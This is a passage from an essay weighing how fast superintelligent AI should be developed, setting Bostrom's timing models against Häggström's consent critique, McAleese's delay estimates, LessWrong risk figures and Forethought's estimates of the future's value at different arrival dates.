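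That answer is weaker than it looks, because living people's interests decide the matter only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value or too uncertain to count at all. If an AI civilisation is worth even 1% less than a human one on average, the loss is still over a hundred billion times the present population. If it is worth 1% more, a takeover becomes desirable, which few people would accept. People who remain in control can also choose to create an AI civilisation later, but they can't undo a loss of control. For a utilitarian who cares about the far future, keeping that choice open for a few years gives up almost nothing.

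The advocate's better argument is that a delay has astronomical value only if it permanently improves the world's course. If it just postpones the same transition, living people are worse off and future people gain nothing. The advocate also doubts that delay makes AI much safer, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through use. That is a good reason to release moderately dangerous systems and learn from them, but not to release a system whose first serious failure could kill everyone.

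### Posterity, preferences and consent

In Bostrom's models, a 97% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. One reader concluded that, by the simplest model, killing 97% of humanity would about break even if the other 3% got 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, and a 97% chance that everybody dies is arguably worse, because it probably leaves no survivors to carry on. Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not whether it is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

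Even a modest concern for future generations makes the preferred launch date much later. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the timing model, people who care only about their own lifespan launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. People who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations wait about 22 years, by which time the risk is 16%.

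The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for publishing the half of the analysis that favours speed and leaving the other half for a future that may never come. Bostrom can say he is only exploring one view, but policymakers may still act on it. Häggström also thinks the models leave out what people actually want. He expects that most ordinary people, if offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the question mad. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they misunderstand their own interests, and he doesn't favour paternalism that might kill everyone.

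Häggström's main demand is consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for it from a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient agrees to an operation on their own body, while a company that launches superintelligence affects everybody, including those who refused.

A dying person who would take the gamble could object that a majority vote to wait condemns them to death. That is a serious cost, but exposing people to a new danger is usually harder to justify than failing to rescue them from an existing one.

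If people must consent to the risks imposed on them, a safety-focused company has to show more than a reduction in total risk. In the worked example, the company lowers the world's total risk from 27% to 26.75%, but this doesn't give it permission to impose the 15% risk that its own system carries. A defender could say that people forced to choose between the two totals would choose the lower one, and they probably would, but nobody has asked them, and they might reject both if they had a free choice.

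### How much risk for a year?

In a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter said they would accept about 0.1 percentage points of extra risk to get AI a year sooner. Another thought this very aggressive, doubted that any government would knowingly accept it, and guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01. The first commenter explained that most of the 0.1 came from the danger that a war or some other shock would put less careful people in charge during the delay. For the benefits of AI alone, they would accept about 0.002 percentage points.

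The advocate of faster AI would accept a year's delay to lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. They estimated that a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, although at today's death rate the figure would be about 620 million.

| Source of the figure | Extra risk for AI a year sooner |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's timing model at 27% risk | 1.75 points |
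| The same model with the actual death rate | 0.5 points |
| The advocate of faster AI | Between 0.1 and 10 points |
| First commenter, including shocks during the delay | 0.1 points |
| Second commenter's guess about society | 0.01 points |
| First commenter, benefits only | 0.002 points |
| "Astronomical Waste", with a billion-year future | 0.0000001 points |

If AI would prevent all 62 million deaths in a year, someone who counted only lives would accept about 0.8 percentage points of risk. A society that accepted only 0.01 points would require nearly 80 lives saved for each life risked. That might reflect concern for future generations, or doubt that AI would save so many people. As the first commenter pointed out, governments aren't always this cautious, since they tolerate a considerable danger from nuclear weapons.

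In the worked example, losing a year of preparation means a loss of at least 2 points. The two figures from Bostrom's timing model are the only specific ones that offset a noticeable part of that loss.

### Other dangers that AI might end

Earlier arrival has one possible benefit that matters even to people who care mainly about the far future, because an aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from everything else that could destroy it.

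In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares the benefit of earlier arrival with the value of more time to prepare. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He puts the yearly risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and other ongoing dangers at about 0.003 percentage points. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

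The case for speed is stronger when it rests on the risks from other new technologies. McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the risk this century from engineered pandemics and other new or unforeseen human-made dangers at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He thinks accelerating AI might lower total risk if these other risks are larger than the risk from AI or are growing.

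But the comparison should be between the risk a year's delay adds and the risk that research removes, rather than the two totals. If the 8 points are spread evenly over the century, a year's delay adds 0.08 points, far less than the one point that research removes. Even if half of the 8 points fell within a single decade, a year's delay in that decade would add only 0.4. Slowing down the other dangerous technologies, as McAleese suggests, would reduce the added risk further.

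A minimal model of AGI deployment, which Bostrom cites, gives a general rule. If other dangers carry a yearly risk x, and the risk of deployment falls at a yearly rate λ, humanity should deploy once the remaining risk is down to

x / (x + λ)

With x at 0.1% and λ at 10%, the threshold is about 1%. With McAleese's steady dangers it is only 0.03%.

The rule also explains why some actors would deploy much sooner. A government that fears a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would deploy once the risk fell to 9%. A company that sees a 10% yearly chance of being overtaken, and considers that as bad as extinction, would deploy at 50%. Safety research can therefore backfire in another way. If a new method lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, the government deploys at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

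### A later world may be better or worse

The date AI arrives affects how good the future is, as well as whether humanity survives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future is worth 30–50% more with the 2035 date than with 2027, and 55–90% more than with 2045. An early date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize extreme power, while a late one gives China and other authoritarian countries more influence.

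If the gain between 2027 and 2035 builds up evenly, each year of delay adds about 4–6% to the value of a future that survives. At a 27% risk of catastrophe, that is worth about as much as lowering the risk by 3–5 percentage points. For someone who cares about the far future, this loss from hurrying could therefore be about as large as the loss from having less time to prepare. After 2035, further delay makes the future worse.

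These figures come from two researchers' guesses, and Forethought calls the work a rough note. They also don't measure what a deliberate delay would do. If AI takes until 2035, the technology has probably proved harder to build, so progress is also slower when AI does arrive, and governments have more time to react. A company that waits a year might give governments and voters an extra year to prepare, but that is only part of the benefit in Forethought's comparison, because waiting can't make the technology harder to build.

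### When it matters who leads

If only living people count and a year of preparation is worth little, faster development can be good whichever company causes it. With b at 1.75 points and a lost year of preparation at McAleese's one point, a three-month speed-up is worth about 0.19 points even when it comes from a careless company. In the worked example, replacing a rival whose risk is only 3 points higher adds 0.15 points. Who leads is then secondary, and a company's safety record is a poor argument for its speed, because its rivals could make nearly the same case.

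For people who care about the far future and prefer that humans stay in control, the case for acceleration depends on who leads. They can't give earlier cures much weight, so the company has to justify its speed by the difference it makes as leader or by its influence on others. That difference may be larger than the gap in catastrophic risk. If a future shaped by the rival would be worth 10% less even without a catastrophe, the 15-point gap would widen to 22 points. But Forethought's worry about extreme power also applies to a careful company, and a good record on alignment is little evidence of how its leaders would use such power.

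A utilitarian who thinks an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one would value a careful leader mainly for protecting people alive today. Someone who insists on consent would say that neither the careful company nor a less careful rival has the right to proceed without it, although the careful one might be more willing to ask.

How much earlier arrival is worth depends on age and health, even among people who care only about their own lives. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year, so hardly any extra risk is worth taking for speed, and who builds the system matters a great deal. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year could reasonably accept about seven more percentage points of risk to have the system now, and might not care much which company built it.
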